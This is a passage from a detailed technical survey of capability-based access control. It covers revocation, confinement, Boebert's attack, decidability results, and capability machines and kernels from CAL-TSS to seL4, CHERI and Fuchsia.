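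A complete reference in E contains the Swiss number, a fingerprint of the hosting process's public key and some hints about where to find the process. Suppose Alice sends Bob such a reference to Carol, and all three are on different machines:

1. Bob's machine uses the hints to contact a process that claims to host Carol.
2. It asks for the process's public key and compares it with the fingerprint.
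3. It checks that the process has the matching private key, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
4. Only then does it send the Swiss number, so an impostor never learns it.

This relies on the encryption and on nobody guessing the number. If the numbers have 128 random bits and a million of them are in use, a guess succeeds with probability 10⁶/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³. Theft is a much greater danger, because the number is plain data. It can end up in a log file or a forwarded email, and anyone who reads it there has the capability. "Only connectivity begets connectivity" then holds only if every channel that can carry text counts as a connection. However, a dishonest machine can misuse only the references that its own objects have received.

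A signed string can instead contain a readable description of what it permits. In SPKI, a certificate standard, an issuer signs a statement that identifies a resource and a kind of access. Changing either makes the signature invalid. Miller and colleagues classify SPKI certificates as keys, because the resource's name also exists separately from the certificate and grants no access by itself. A deputy can therefore receive a name from one party and apply a certificate from another.

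Access tokens on the web can leave the same gap. *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) describes a system that used OAuth tokens and was still open to the attack. In Karp's test, Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service in the request. If Bob cannot then use Alice's permissions to call Carol's service, the system is vulnerable. Karp expects designers to reply that Bob could log in as Alice, but that would give Bob far more access than the task needs.

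Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let a holder restrict a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key *K* and signs a new token with *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier), where *H* is a keyed hash function whose output nobody can compute without the key. To add a condition such as "read only", the holder computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, condition), attaches the condition and replaces *s*₀ with *s*₁. The next holder can add more conditions in the same way but cannot remove this one, because that would require working out *s*₀ from *s*₁. The issuer knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with the token's signature and check each condition. Anyone who obtains *K* can issue tokens. A stolen macaroon works for the thief as long as its conditions hold, so issuers often add an expiry time.

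*A distributed capability-based architecture for the Transform model* (Sandhu and Suri, 1993) proposes another precaution, which is to write the holder's identity into the capability. A thief who cannot pass as the holder then cannot use a copy. But the service has to verify who is presenting the capability, and the holder can no longer delegate access just by handing it over.

Signed tokens also usually contain a fixed set of permissions, which is awkward if the policy depends on what has already happened. If a device may perform a second operation only after a first, the server has to revoke the token and issue another after the first operation. *HCAP* (2018), a design for small networked devices, puts the permitted sequence into the token. Each use moves the token to the next state and invalidates the previous version.

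### POSIX capabilities

Linux took the superuser flags it calls "capabilities" from a proposed POSIX standard. CAP_CHOWN, for example, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. No flag covers a single file, and because the set of flags is fixed, creating a file does not create a flag for it. Miller and colleagues added property G to their list for this reason. The flags otherwise fit the model of capabilities as rows, since the system stores them with the process, but they cannot support least privilege on their own.

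The flags are also ambient, meaning that the kernel applies them without the process selecting them. A process with CAP_CHOWN still specifies a file by name. If Tymshare's compiler had held a flag for writing to any file, a user could have overwritten the billing file in the same way. Duffy acknowledges that the flags allow finer control than Unix otherwise offers, but considers them closer to ordinary access control than to true capabilities.

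## Passing on, confining and revoking access

Once Alice has sent Bob a reference to Carol, Bob can use it without asking Alice again and can pass it to any object he can reach. Critics therefore object that Alice cannot take the access back, that capabilities will leak to programs that should not have them, and that nobody can find out who has access to what. Each objection is true of some capability systems, and the last is partly true of all of them.

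### Withdrawing access with a forwarder

Once Bob holds a capability, only he can remove it from his list; even the resource's creator cannot. Redell (1974) pointed out in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* that Alice can't reduce Bob's rights by sending him a weaker capability as a replacement. Bob may keep both, so she has to assume he has the combined rights of the two.

Redell considered several ways around this. Alice could search Bob's memory and erase the capability, but only if Bob had accepted Alice's complete control. Bob would also have to stop running during the search so that it couldn't move the capability, and the search would miss any copies that had already reached other programs. The system could mark the capability as uncopyable, but then Bob could not even pass it as an argument in a call, which Redell thought made it virtually useless. The owner of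 an object could also change the object's internal ID, but that would invalidate every capability for the object, including those of people who should keep their access.

The solution is for Alice never to give Bob the reference to Carol at all. Miller and colleagues describe it with two small intermediaries, F and R:

1. Alice creates R, which holds a reference to Carol, and F, which holds a reference to R.
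2. Alice sends Bob the reference to F and keeps the one to R.
3. Bob sends F the messages it would have sent to Carol. F passes them to R, and R passes them to Carol.
4. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol.

Bob still has its capability for F, but F no longer forwards anything. Nobody can revoke the capability itself, but Alice has revoked the access it gave. Miller and Shapiro write a slightly simpler version, which they call a caretaker, in fewer than twenty lines of E. The forwarding object and the revoking object share one variable that refers to Carol, and revocation sets that variable to null.

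Suppose Bob now wants to share this access with Ted. Bob has only F to give, and both lose access when Alice stops R. Bob can instead create a second pair, F2 and R2, in which R2 holds the reference to F, and give F2 to Ted. Ted's messages then pass through F2, R2, F and R before they reach Carol, and Bob can cut off Ted alone by stopping R2.

| Event | Bob can use Carol | Ted can use Carol |
|---|---|---|
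| Nobody revokes | yes | yes |
| Bob stops R2 | yes | no |
| Alice stops R | no | no |

If Ted had also received access to Carol from Dave, that access would survive both revocations. Ownership cannot express this kind of revocation. An owner could let Bob revoke Ted's access by making Bob an owner too, but Bob could then interfere with programs it had never dealt with.

Redell's own design put the forwarding into the operating system, because calling another program for every memory access would have been slow. Alice creates a tiny memory segment, the link, and turns a capability for it into an "indirect" capability. She then copies her capability for the target into the link, reduces the rights on that copy, and gives Bob the indirect capability. When Bob uses it, the system follows the link and allows only the rights that appear at every step. Alice can later revoke part of Bob's access,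 for example by reducing the copy from reading and writing to reading alone. The capability Bob receives must be indirect because he could use an ordinary capability for the link to read out the target's capability and then bypass the link permanently.

### What revocation costs

Every link in a chain adds work to every access. Redell expected his scheme to create large numbers of tiny segments, and a chain that led back to itself would have caused an endless loop. He concluded that revocation should be built into the base system, where it would be faster and harder to misuse. Paul Karger, who studied the performance of capability systems in the 1980s, suggested that the hardware could cache where each chain ends. According to Miller and colleagues, the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS use this optimisation.

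A more serious drawback is that Alice must decide that access should be revocable before granting it, because a forwarder created afterwards has no effect on a direct reference that Bob already has. If she didn't plan for this, she has to copy the resource, destroy the original, and give a new reference to everyone who should still have access. The owner of a file with an access control list can delete Bob's entry at any time without preparation, though this does not always end access immediately, since a Unix process that has already opened the file keeps its descriptor.

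A forwarder's clients can also get direct references that bypass it. Miller and Shapiro's caretaker works only if Carol never gives its clients a direct reference to Carol. Similarly, if Carol is a directory and Bob looks up a file through F, Bob may get a direct reference to the file and can go on using it after Alice stops R. A membrane is a forwarder that wraps each reference passing through it in another forwarder and can disable them all at once. It takes more code than a simple forwarder, and Bob still keeps any data already copied.

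In 2015 the security researcher Peter Gutmann compared *Capability Myths Demolished* to a defence of monorails or communism, in which carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" any objection. This is unfair to forwarders, since the CAP-III system at Cambridge used Redell's method in practice. But his criticism is reasonable when applied to programmers' habits, because if most programmers on a system pass direct references because that is easier, most access on that system will be irrevocable even if the model allows revocation.

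### Boebert's attack

The claim that capabilities inevitably leak goes back largely to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. He argued that an unmodified capability machine cannot enforce the rules that military systems use to keep secrets. These systems assign a clearance to each program and a classification to each resource, and apply two rules:

- Under the *Simple Security Property*, a program may read only resources classified at or below its clearance.
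- Under the *\*-Property*, pronounced "star property", a program may write only to resources classified at or above its clearance.

Together they allow information to move up but not down. Boebert's example has a low program called Alice, a high program called Bob, and two memory segments, Low and High. Each program receives exactly the capabilities that the rules allow. Alice can read and write Low and can write to High, while Bob can read and write High and can read Low. The attack then takes three steps:

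1. Alice writes its capability for writing to Low into the Low segment itself.
2. Bob, which may read Low, takes this capability out.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses its new capability to write the secret into Low, where Alice can read it.

Alice could equally have written the capability straight into High. Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works on the machine Boebert described. It depends, however, on the premise that a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data, and in nearly all capability systems this is false. The kernel or the language distinguishes capabilities from data, so a system can grant the right to read or write one without the other. The following rights enforce both of the military rules:

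| Program | Rights to Low | Rights to High |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read and write data and capabilities | write data |
| Bob | read data | read and write data and capabilities |

Alice can still put the capability into Low, but Bob can only read data from Low, and Alice can only write data to High. Information therefore moves up as intended, and no capability crosses between the levels.

EROS has another way to block the route through Low, using the "weak" capabilities described in lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002). A program that fetches a capability through a weak one receives a read-only version that is also weak. If Bob had a weak capability for Low and used it to fetch Alice's write capability, it would receive one that permits only reading.

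Miller and Shapiro show that an ordinary program can do the same job. A trusted program creates a variable and two objects, one that stores an integer in the variable and one that reads it. It gives the first object to the low program and the second to the high one. If the low program tries to send a capability, the first object rejects it because it is not an integer. Unlike the table of separate rights, this defence depends on the code of the two objects, which is only a few lines long.

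The evidence for the general claim was always thin. Kain and Landwehr repeated it in 1987, but according to Miller and Shapiro, they supported it only by citing and summarizing Boebert. Gong cited Boebert again in 1989. In 2003, Boebert called his own paper "no more than an offhand remark" and said it was important because it had prompted Kain and Landwehr's.

Boebert's result does hold for systems in which a capability is a string of bits, such as Amoeba, because any channel that carries data can also carry the string. The same reasoning applies to web tokens. Miller and colleagues note that the designers of some systems that use such strings have found ways to prevent the problem. In *Comparing capability systems*, a 2026 discussion between Karp and Miller, Karp remarks that any capability system can use caretakers, so the issuer of a token can make it revocable even if the issuer cannot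 control where it goes.

### Factories and the EROS proof

Separate rights for data and capabilities limit what programs can pass to one another, but a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program also has to know what references the program starts with to be sure that it cannot leak the data. In 1973 Lampson called the problem of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

KeyKOS solved this with *factories*, which create new instances of a program. In Miller and Shapiro's simplified version, Cassie wants to enter her financial data into a calculator program written by Max, whom she does not trust:

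1. Max gives the calculator's code to a factory maker that both he and Cassie trust. He receives a factory and sends it to Cassie.
2. Cassie checks that the factory carries a mark that only the factory maker can apply.
3. She asks the factory for a new calculator and supplies all the references it will start with.

A genuine factory contains code, which is plain data, and no references to anything outside, so the calculator starts with only what Cassie gave it. If she gave it a window but no network connection, it cannot send her data to Max, whatever its code does. She does not have to inspect the code, so Max can keep it private. Two calculators from the same factory cannot communicate unless Cassie connects them.

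This works only for programs that Cassie creates. If Max offers her a calculator that is already running, she cannot tell what it is connected to. She also cannot simply remove those connections, because other people may have given the program that access for their own purposes. Miller and Shapiro answer that she can refuse programs that are already running and require a factory instead.

Real programs often need some references from their supplier. EROS therefore has *constructors*, which sort a program's initial capabilities into those that cannot carry information out and those that might, called "holes". The customer can refuse a program that has any holes she has not authorised. Shapiro (2005), who designed EROS, explained on a mailing list that the system can determine whether a new program will be confined when it creates the program. The check is static, so it does not require watching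 the program run.

In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof of this mechanism, using a model of a class of capability systems that includes EROS. They showed that a program that passes the initial checks stays confined as it runs and exchanges messages. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory summarises the result as showing that EROS "uses a correct test of confinement". Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly from the proof that any capability system with independent controls on data and capability transfer can enforce both confinement and the \*-Property. The proof does not show that the kernel's code matches the model. Shapiro accepts that EROS may have bugs but argues that this is still an improvement on POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, which in his view has no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour that code could violate.

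Some critics concede that programs need a channel to share capabilities, but conclude that everyone must then trust any program that receives one. Wallach and colleagues argued this in 1997 about Java, where any number of programs can receive one. Fong (2006) reports the common complaint that nothing can prevent a capability from spreading further once a program receives it. This is true if the receiver has its own connections to other programs, but a confined program, such as a calculator, has no outside connection through which to pass the capability on.

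### What an auditor can compute

To find out whether Ted could ever obtain access to a file, an auditor has to consider every way in which the access matrix might change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with a model that consists of a matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command can check for rights in particular cells. It then performs a list of primitive operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or resource. One of their examples lets a file's owner give someone permission to read it:

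`if own in (owner, file) then enter read into (friend, file)`

In this model, a system is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that did not already contain it. No algorithm can decide safety for every system in the model. The proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Subjects represent the squares of the machine's tape, and rights represent the symbols written there. One particular right can enter a new cell only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

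Harrison and colleagues left open that an algorithm might decide safety for one system or for whole classes of systems. They gave such an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation, but said such systems were "not terribly realistic". In their own example, creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects two errors in the original paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation systems. The main result stands, but Tripunitara and Li question whether the original definition of safety is the useful one. Under that definition, a right "leaks" whenever a command enters it into a cell that lacked it immediately before. If an owner removes Joe's permission to read a file and later restores it, that counts as a leak, even though Joe had that permission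 at the start. Tripunitara and Li therefore also compare later states with the starting one. They show that even the most specific question, whether a particular subject can gain a particular right to a particular resource, is undecidable for the general model.

For the take-grant model the answer is easy to compute. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in 1976 too, and O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the two results. The model is a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called "take" and "grant". A subject can change the graph in four ways:

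- *Take:* if Alice has the take right over Bob, Alice can copy any right that Bob has.
- *Grant:* if Alice has the grant right over Bob, Alice can give Bob any right that Alice has.
- *Create:* Alice can create a new object and have any rights over it.
- *Remove:* Alice can give up a right.

In the simplest case, where every object is an active subject, Ted can obtain the right to read a file if somebody has it now and a chain of take and grant rights connects the two, whatever direction those rights run in. Suppose Alice can take from Bob, but Bob wants a right that Alice has. Bob creates a mailbox over which he has take and grant rights. Alice takes Bob's right to grant to the mailbox and grants the mailbox the right Bob wants, which Bob then takes. An algorithm therefore only has to follow connections, ignoring their direction, to determine whether Ted can obtain the right.

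This calculation assumes that every program passes on whatever it can, which is sensible for a stranger's program but too pessimistic for a forwarder. The graph connects Bob to Carol through F and R, so the algorithm reports that Bob might obtain a direct reference to Carol, even though the code of F and R shows that they never pass one on. Miller and Shapiro distinguish bounds based only on the arrangement of references from tighter ones that also consider how some programs behave. Alice can use the first kind for Bob, whose code might do anything, and the second for the forwarder. The tighter bound is only as reliable as Alice's understanding of the forwarder's code, which is a good reason to keep forwarders short.

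### Listing everyone with access

In 1984 Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of every subject with access to a compromised object. In the forwarder example, the list for Carol would include Alice and R but omit Bob and Ted, although both can use Carol. Miller and Shapiro point out that nobody has to be malicious for this to happen, since Alice makes the list incomplete by following good practice and giving Bob less than full access.

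An access control list serves the officer better because it keeps the accounts that may use a file in one place, where the owner can also edit them. Searching every capability list would find the direct holders, but these would be processes and objects that might not be clearly connected to any person. Alice can get some of the same benefits by giving each recipient a separate forwarder and recording who received which. She could then cut off one recipient without affecting the others, but her records would not show whom the recipients had shared their access with. An access control list is therefore more convenient for an organisation that has to tell an inspector which employees may read a record.

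However, the list omits anyone to whom Bob sends the file's contents, and it does not distinguish between Bob's programs. According to Miller and colleagues, anyone who can change one entry can usually change the whole list, so an owner has no simple way to let Bob manage only Ted's access.

### Relayed data and covert channels

Neither kind of system stops a program from passing data it can read to another program it can communicate with. A program can relay access in the same way. If Bob has a capability for Carol and can exchange messages with Ted, Ted can ask Bob to perform operations on Carol and send back the results. As long as Bob cooperates, Ted hardly needs the capability himself. Forbidding Bob to pass on capabilities therefore achieves little unless the system also restricts the data that Bob and Ted exchange.

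Confinement does restrict it, but only on channels the system provides for communication. A *covert channel* uses something else, such as timing. Suppose Cassie's calculator shares a processor with another of Max's programs, which has a network connection. The calculator could compute intensively for one second to signal a 1 and stay idle for one second to signal a 0, while the other program measured how fast its own work ran. Miller and Shapiro exclude such channels from their claims about confinement because their model covers only the effects programs can cause by sending messages.

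Redell observed that covert channels cannot carry capabilities in a system like his, because sending a capability's bits does not transfer the capability. The calculator could leak Cassie's figures this way, but not her access to the file that contains them. If a capability is a secret string, however, it can leak too. At one bit per second, the calculator could send a 128-bit secret in just over two minutes, and Max's other program could then use the capability.

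## Capability computers and operating systems since 1966

Every capability system must store its capabilities and let programs use them. How it does this affects the speed of each access and what happens to the capabilities when the machine is switched off. Designers have used kernel tables, special registers and tagged memory. Most also needed a separate solution for disks, because a disk stores capabilities and data as the same ordinary bits.

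### Early designs and CAL-TSS

Besides capability lists, Dennis and Van Horn's design for a supervisor included *entry capabilities*, which let a program offer a service without exposing the resources behind it. When a caller uses one, the supervisor starts a new process with the service's own capability list and adds one capability chosen by the caller. Neither side can use anything else that belongs to the other. Tymshare's compiler could have run this way, with the statistics file in its own list and the debugging file supplied by the caller.

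The first running system based on these ideas was the time-sharing system for MIT's PDP-1. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, it served five typewriters and used capabilities only for fairly large resources such as terminals, tapes and drums. Students used it until the mid-1970s. Funding for the Chicago machine, which put capabilities in registers, ran out before its designers could finish it.

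CAL-TSS was a more ambitious attempt. A team at Berkeley built this general-purpose operating system for a Control Data 6400 between 1968 and 1971, and two of its members, Lampson and Sturgis (1976), in *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, later explained what had gone right and wrong. To read a file, a program told the kernel which operation it wanted and gave the file's position in its capability list, say 2. The kernel then did the following:

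1. It found the capability at position 2 and checked that it was for a file and included the right to read.
2. It took two numbers from the capability, a unique name for the file and an index into a central table of objects.
3. It went to that entry in the table and compared the unique name there with the one in the capability.
4. If they matched, it used the memory address in the entry to find the file and copied the data to the program.

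The kernel never reused a unique name, so a capability for a deleted file failed at step 3 even if the table entry now belonged to something else. The kernel could also move a file in memory by changing one address, without searching for every capability that referred to the file.

The designers had estimated that the machine could serve 200 people doing simple interactive work. At the end it could support about 15, and the limit was memory rather than processor time. The system was fairly reliable. During its last three months it ran for at least eight hours each working day and crashed 18 times. Fourteen crashes came from software above the kernel and left the kernel working. Lampson and Sturgis believed hardware caused three others and did not know the cause of the last.

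Storing capabilities on disk caused the most trouble. The kernel only read and wrote bits on the disk, and left a higher layer of software to move objects between disk and memory. To restore a saved capability list, that layer would have had to turn bits into capabilities. An unrestricted operation for this would have let it forge a capability for anything, including the kernel's own objects. The team therefore kept files and directories on disk and everything else in memory. They expected the objects in memory to take up little space, but they took up a significant amount. Directories also needed permanent stand-ins for temporary objects, such as connections to devices. The table linking the stand-ins to those objects was lost whenever the system restarted, which happened at least once a day.

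Lampson and Sturgis later found a solution. The kernel could divide its objects into regions and let the higher layer create capabilities only for objects in its own region. That layer already controlled those objects, so it would gain little new power.

Lampson and Sturgis still counted capabilities among the system's successes. They blamed its cancellation on too many untested ideas, inexperienced managers, and the team's gross underestimate of the work needed to turn a kernel into an operating system that ordinary programmers could use. Speed was also a problem. Sending signals and copying small blocks of data took about half the running time of a program that only read a disk file at full speed. Lampson and Sturgis thought that special treatment of the most common operations could have halved the time they took, but that only hardware support would solve the problem.

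### The Plessey 250 and the Cambridge CAP

The Plessey System 250 was the first working computer with capability hardware and the first on the market. Plessey, a British company, designed it to control telephone exchanges, with a target of 50 years between failures.

Its memory was divided into segments, blocks of varying length that held either data or capabilities. Before using a segment, a program had to load a capability for it into one of eight capability registers. The processor looked up the segment's address and length in a central table and stored them in the register along with the access rights. To access the segment, the program then gave the register's number and a position in the segment, and the processor checked both the position and the type of access. The processor consulted the table only when it loaded a register, so later accesses were fast.

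Plessey's system also avoided the disk problem of CAL-TSS. A capability in memory contained an index into the central table. When the operating system moved a segment of capabilities to disk, it replaced each index with the disk address of the segment the capability referred to, and it reversed the change when it loaded the capabilities back into memory. Because the operating system did the conversion, no other program needed the power to create capabilities from bits.

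In one compromise for speed, the designers let five capability registers keep their contents when a program called a service, so a caller that didn't clear them gave the service extra access. British military communications systems were still using the machine in the early 1980s.

The Cambridge CAP computer loaded capabilities into its registers automatically. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System* (Wilkes and Needham, 1979) describes the machine's design, which began in 1970, and the lessons from its use since 1976. To reach a word in memory, a program specified a capability segment, a capability in that segment and the word's position in the memory that the capability covered. If the capability was not already in one of 64 internal registers, the hardware fetched it. Without these registers, an ordinary user process would have needed four extra memory references to reach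 each word.

CAP's designers wanted any process to be able to manage other processes as an operating system does. A teacher, for example, might receive a share of the machine and divide it among students. A capability on CAP therefore referred to an entry in a list belonging to the process that held it, and that entry referred to a capability held by the parent process. The parent could write the child's list directly, because nothing it wrote there could give the child access that the parent lacked.

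But this design could unexpectedly let a parent process reach data that a service was meant to protect. Suppose a teacher's program is the parent of a student's process, which calls a service that can read a confidential table but reveals only averages. If a hardware interrupt stops the process while it is running the service's code, the system saves the contents of the registers where the teacher's program can read them, and that program may find a way to reach the whole table. So a parent could not safely pass a child the right to call such a service, yet the filing system depended on calls of this kind. The designers gave up on deeper hierarchies and put all user processes directly under one central manager. They kept the local lists, which made it hard to pass capabilities between processes.

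Wilkes and Needham were more positive about how capabilities divided the software into parts. Each protected procedure had a complete record of the code, data and other resources it could use, so it was easy to replace one part or move it into a separate process. When something corrupted data, the programmers could examine only the procedures that had capabilities for that data. But the system's own software did not follow the principle of least privilege very well. An audit by D. J. Cook found many unnecessary privileges. These existed partly because programmers had kept adding functions to one component without separating the access each function needed. By the time they noticed the problem, everything that used the component worked and they had little reason to change it.

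CAP also kept any object on disk as long as a capability for it existed anywhere, and the object's owner had no way to revoke that capability. Wilkes and Needham defended this by comparing a capability to a ticket that stays valid forever. They questioned whether revocation was necessary, and suggested that capabilities that lapsed at the end of a user's session might be enough.

### Hydra and rights amplification

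Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hydra in the 1970s for a computer that connected up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers. The hardware did not support capabilities, so a program had to call the kernel for every operation on an object. They designed Hydra for experiments with operating systems, and users could add new kinds of objects with the same protection as the built-in ones.

This raised a new problem. Suppose Alice can send messages to a port, an object that stores messages until another program collects them. She should be able to add a message but not to read or alter the port's internal data. The code that adds the message, however, has to be able to alter the internal data of every port in the system. It could keep a full capability for each port, but it would then have to find the right one for each request, much as a confused deputy has to choose among its permissions.

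Hydra solved this with *rights amplification*, which lets a type's own code obtain more access to an object than its caller has:

1. Alice calls the `send` procedure and passes it her limited capability for the port and a capability for the message.
2. The procedure's capability list contains a template that specifies the type "port", the rights a caller must have and the rights the procedure should receive.
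3. The kernel checks Alice's capability against the template. If the type or rights are wrong, the call fails.
4. If they are right, the kernel gives the running procedure a capability for the same port with the extra rights.
5. The procedure adds the message and returns. Alice still has only her limited capability.

The procedure got extra access only to the port that Alice chose, and it could not amplify a capability for a different type of object. Only someone with a suitable capability for the type itself could create a template for amplifying capabilities of that type. Users still had to trust the code for each type, since a bug in `send` could damage any port passed to it.

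Any change to an object required a separate "modify" right, which amplification could not restore. If Alice removed this right before passing an object to a procedure, the procedure could not change the object through that capability. By removing another right, she could prevent the procedure from keeping the capability after it returned.

Hydra kept its objects on disk when they were not in use. Each capability contained its object's unique 64-bit name, which the kernel replaced with a memory address when a program first used the capability. Lampson and Sturgis thought that they had confused a kernel with an operating system in their own work, and that Hydra's developers had repeated the mistake.

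### System/38 and the Intel 432

The IBM System/38, a business computer from the late 1970s, kept its capabilities in tagged memory. Each pointer took up 16 bytes and had four tag bits, one for each 32-bit word. The hardware accepted it as a pointer only if all four bits were set.

Every object on the System/38 had a permanent address in one very large address space, and the system fetched it from disk when a program used it, so programs did not need to move data between memory and files. The hardware saved each page's tags with the page and restored them when it returned to memory. The System/38 had two kinds of pointer. An authorised pointer contained access rights and worked like an ordinary capability, so nobody could revoke it. An unauthorised pointer only identified the object, and the system checked the user's profile each time a program used the pointer. This let the owner withdraw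 access, but each access took longer, and passing the pointer to another user did not pass on any access. IBM kept the single address space and tagged pointers in the AS/400, introduced in 1988, and in its descendants, which companies still use.

Wilkes and Needham had objected to tagged memory because it made every word longer and scattered capabilities among the data. They thought the system would have to search large parts of memory to save or delete objects. IBM's System/38 showed that a commercial machine could manage the tags, which took one bit for every 32 and added about 3% to memory. IBM avoided some of the searching by never reusing an object's identifier, so a pointer to a deleted object failed.

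Intel tried to put most of a system like Hydra into a microprocessor, the iAPX 432. It began the design in 1975 and released the processor in 1981, after more than 100 person-years of work on chip design and layout. Each memory segment had one part for data and another for capabilities, and the hardware kept the two separate. To read a byte, the processor might need four memory references: one to the capability, two to tables that gave the segment's location and one to the byte itself. Small caches on the chip often avoided some of these.

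Procedure calls were especially slow because each call received its own set of capabilities. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes and just under 100 on a later version, which prepared some of the objects in advance. By 1983 universities and customers had just over 100 systems, very few for a microprocessor.

### Saved system state in KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS began at Tymshare in the 1970s as GNOSIS. Hardy was its principal designer. It ran on IBM mainframes and entered production use in 1983. Almost everything in the system was built from pages, which held data, and nodes, which each held a fixed number of capabilities.

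The KeyKOS kernel managed the disk itself, whereas CAL-TSS left this to a higher layer. Every few minutes the kernel saved a checkpoint, a copy of the entire system's state, including running programs and their capabilities. After a power failure, everything continued from the last checkpoint, so programs didn't need a special way to save their capabilities or obtain them again after a restart. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger et al., 1992) describes a trade fair demonstration in which someone unplugged the computer. Within 30 seconds of the power returning, the system was running again with its windows as they had been.

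A checkpoint has to record the whole system at one moment. Suppose Alice moves her only capability for a file to Bob while the kernel is saving their state. If the disk received Alice's state from after the move and Bob's from before it, neither would have the capability after a restart. EROS, Shapiro's new version of the KeyKOS design for ordinary PCs, prevented this by briefly stopping all programs and marking every changed page and node. The programs then resumed while the kernel wrote the marked objects to disk. The kernel copied any marked object it had not yet written before letting a program change it. On a machine with 256 megabytes of memory, the pause lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

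Whole-system checkpoints also preserve corrupted memory, so a program that has it will still have it after a restart. Work done since the last checkpoint is lost, even if its results have already been sent outside the system, so a bank could not rely on checkpoints alone to record a payment. KeyKOS let databases write important changes to disk immediately. EROS remained a research system, and its developers later moved to successor projects.

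### seL4, CHERI and Fuchsia

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. It keeps capabilities in kernel tables and records which ones a program has derived from others. A program with the original can therefore tell the kernel to delete every capability derived from it, even if other programs now hold them. This avoids the need to put a forwarder in place beforehand, but only a kernel that controls all the tables can do it.

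The kernel does not save capabilities when the machine shuts down. At startup it gives the first program capabilities for all the available memory and devices, and that program creates the others and gives them their capabilities. This works well in a vehicle, where the set of programs rarely changes, but a desktop computer would need additional software to record what access each program had.

Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel behave as the kernel's formal specification says. Later proofs showed that, in suitable configurations, the kernel prevents programs without the necessary capabilities from changing data or learning its contents. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users of those processors do not have to trust the compiler.

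The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware and some unverified low-level code work correctly, and they do not cover information leaks through timing. A device that can write directly to memory could bypass the kernel unless the system restricts it. The proofs also cannot show that a designer has distributed capabilities sensibly. If the startup program gives a network driver access to a private file, seL4 will correctly allow the driver to read it.

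In an American defence research programme, engineers rebuilt the flight software of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter around the seL4 kernel. Testers who had full control of a Linux system inside one compartment could crash that system but could not break into the rest of the software. The Chinese car maker NIO uses seL4 in its vehicle operating system. By 2025 the proof of seL4's correct behaviour covered versions for 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but not versions that run on several cores at once.

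CHERI brings tagged capabilities to modern processors. Researchers at Cambridge and SRI International began the project in 2010. On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI pointer has 128 bits for its address, limits and permissions, plus a tag. The program uses it in ordinary load and store instructions. Many attacks on C programs depend on writing past the end of a buffer. If a CHERI pointer covers a 100-byte buffer and the program tries to use it to write a 101st byte, the processor stops the write.

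The tag adds less than 1% to memory, but doubling the size of pointers can add much more in programs with many of them. Wilkes and Needham's concern about searching still applies, because disabling old pointers to released memory requires sweeping through memory, usually for many released blocks at once. CHERI protects memory but does not by itself control access to files, so a program on CheriBSD, a version of Unix for these processors, can still open files with its user's permissions.

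Arm distributed a prototype CHERI processor called Morello in 2022, mainly for research. In 2025, engineers were still working on a standard version for RISC-V processors, and companies were preparing small chips for embedded devices. No widely sold phone or desktop computer used CHERI.

Capabilities in Google's Fuchsia are called *handles*. A handle is a number that refers to an entry in the kernel's table for a process, as a Unix file descriptor does, but Fuchsia also uses handles for processes, memory and communication channels. A new process has only the handles its creator gives it. A process can copy a handle and give the copy fewer rights. It loses a handle when it sends it through a channel, so it must make a copy first to keep access. Most operations require a handle, but a few, such as reading a clock, do not.

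Google started installing Fuchsia on its Nest Hub smart displays in 2021. In 2025, these displays were still the main consumer products running Fuchsia, and Google's phones still used Android.

### Why few entered general use

Much of the Intel 432's slowness had causes other than capabilities, which critics often say are too slow. In *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988), Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen found that the machine lost 25% to 35% of its potential speed because its compiler produced poor code, and another 5% to 10% because of design choices that had little to do with capabilities. For example, instructions could begin at any bit and could not contain constants, so the processor had to fetch these from elsewhere. The capability hardware also slowed the machine, but its performance would have disappointed buyers even without that hardware.

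EROS provides a better test because it ran on an ordinary processor. In *EROS* (1999), Shapiro, Smith and Farber compared it with Linux on a 400 MHz Pentium II. These are four of their seven measurements:

| Operation | Linux | EROS |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Switch between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Send a small message through a pipe | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |
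| Create a process | 1.92 ms | 0.66 ms |

EROS was slower only on the simplest system call, where checking a capability is a large part of the work. The designers of EROS chose the tests and measured single operations rather than complete applications, which limits the comparison. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a capability system without special hardware must be slow.

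Later measurements show that message speed depends heavily on the implementation. In *SkyBridge* (2019), Mi and colleagues timed a message from one program to another and the reply on an Intel processor. The exchange took 986 processor cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Zircon, Fuchsia's kernel. All three use capabilities, so capabilities alone cannot explain the eightfold difference. Even the slowest exchange would take only about three microseconds on a 3 GHz processor, but a system that divides its work among many small programs sends such messages very often.

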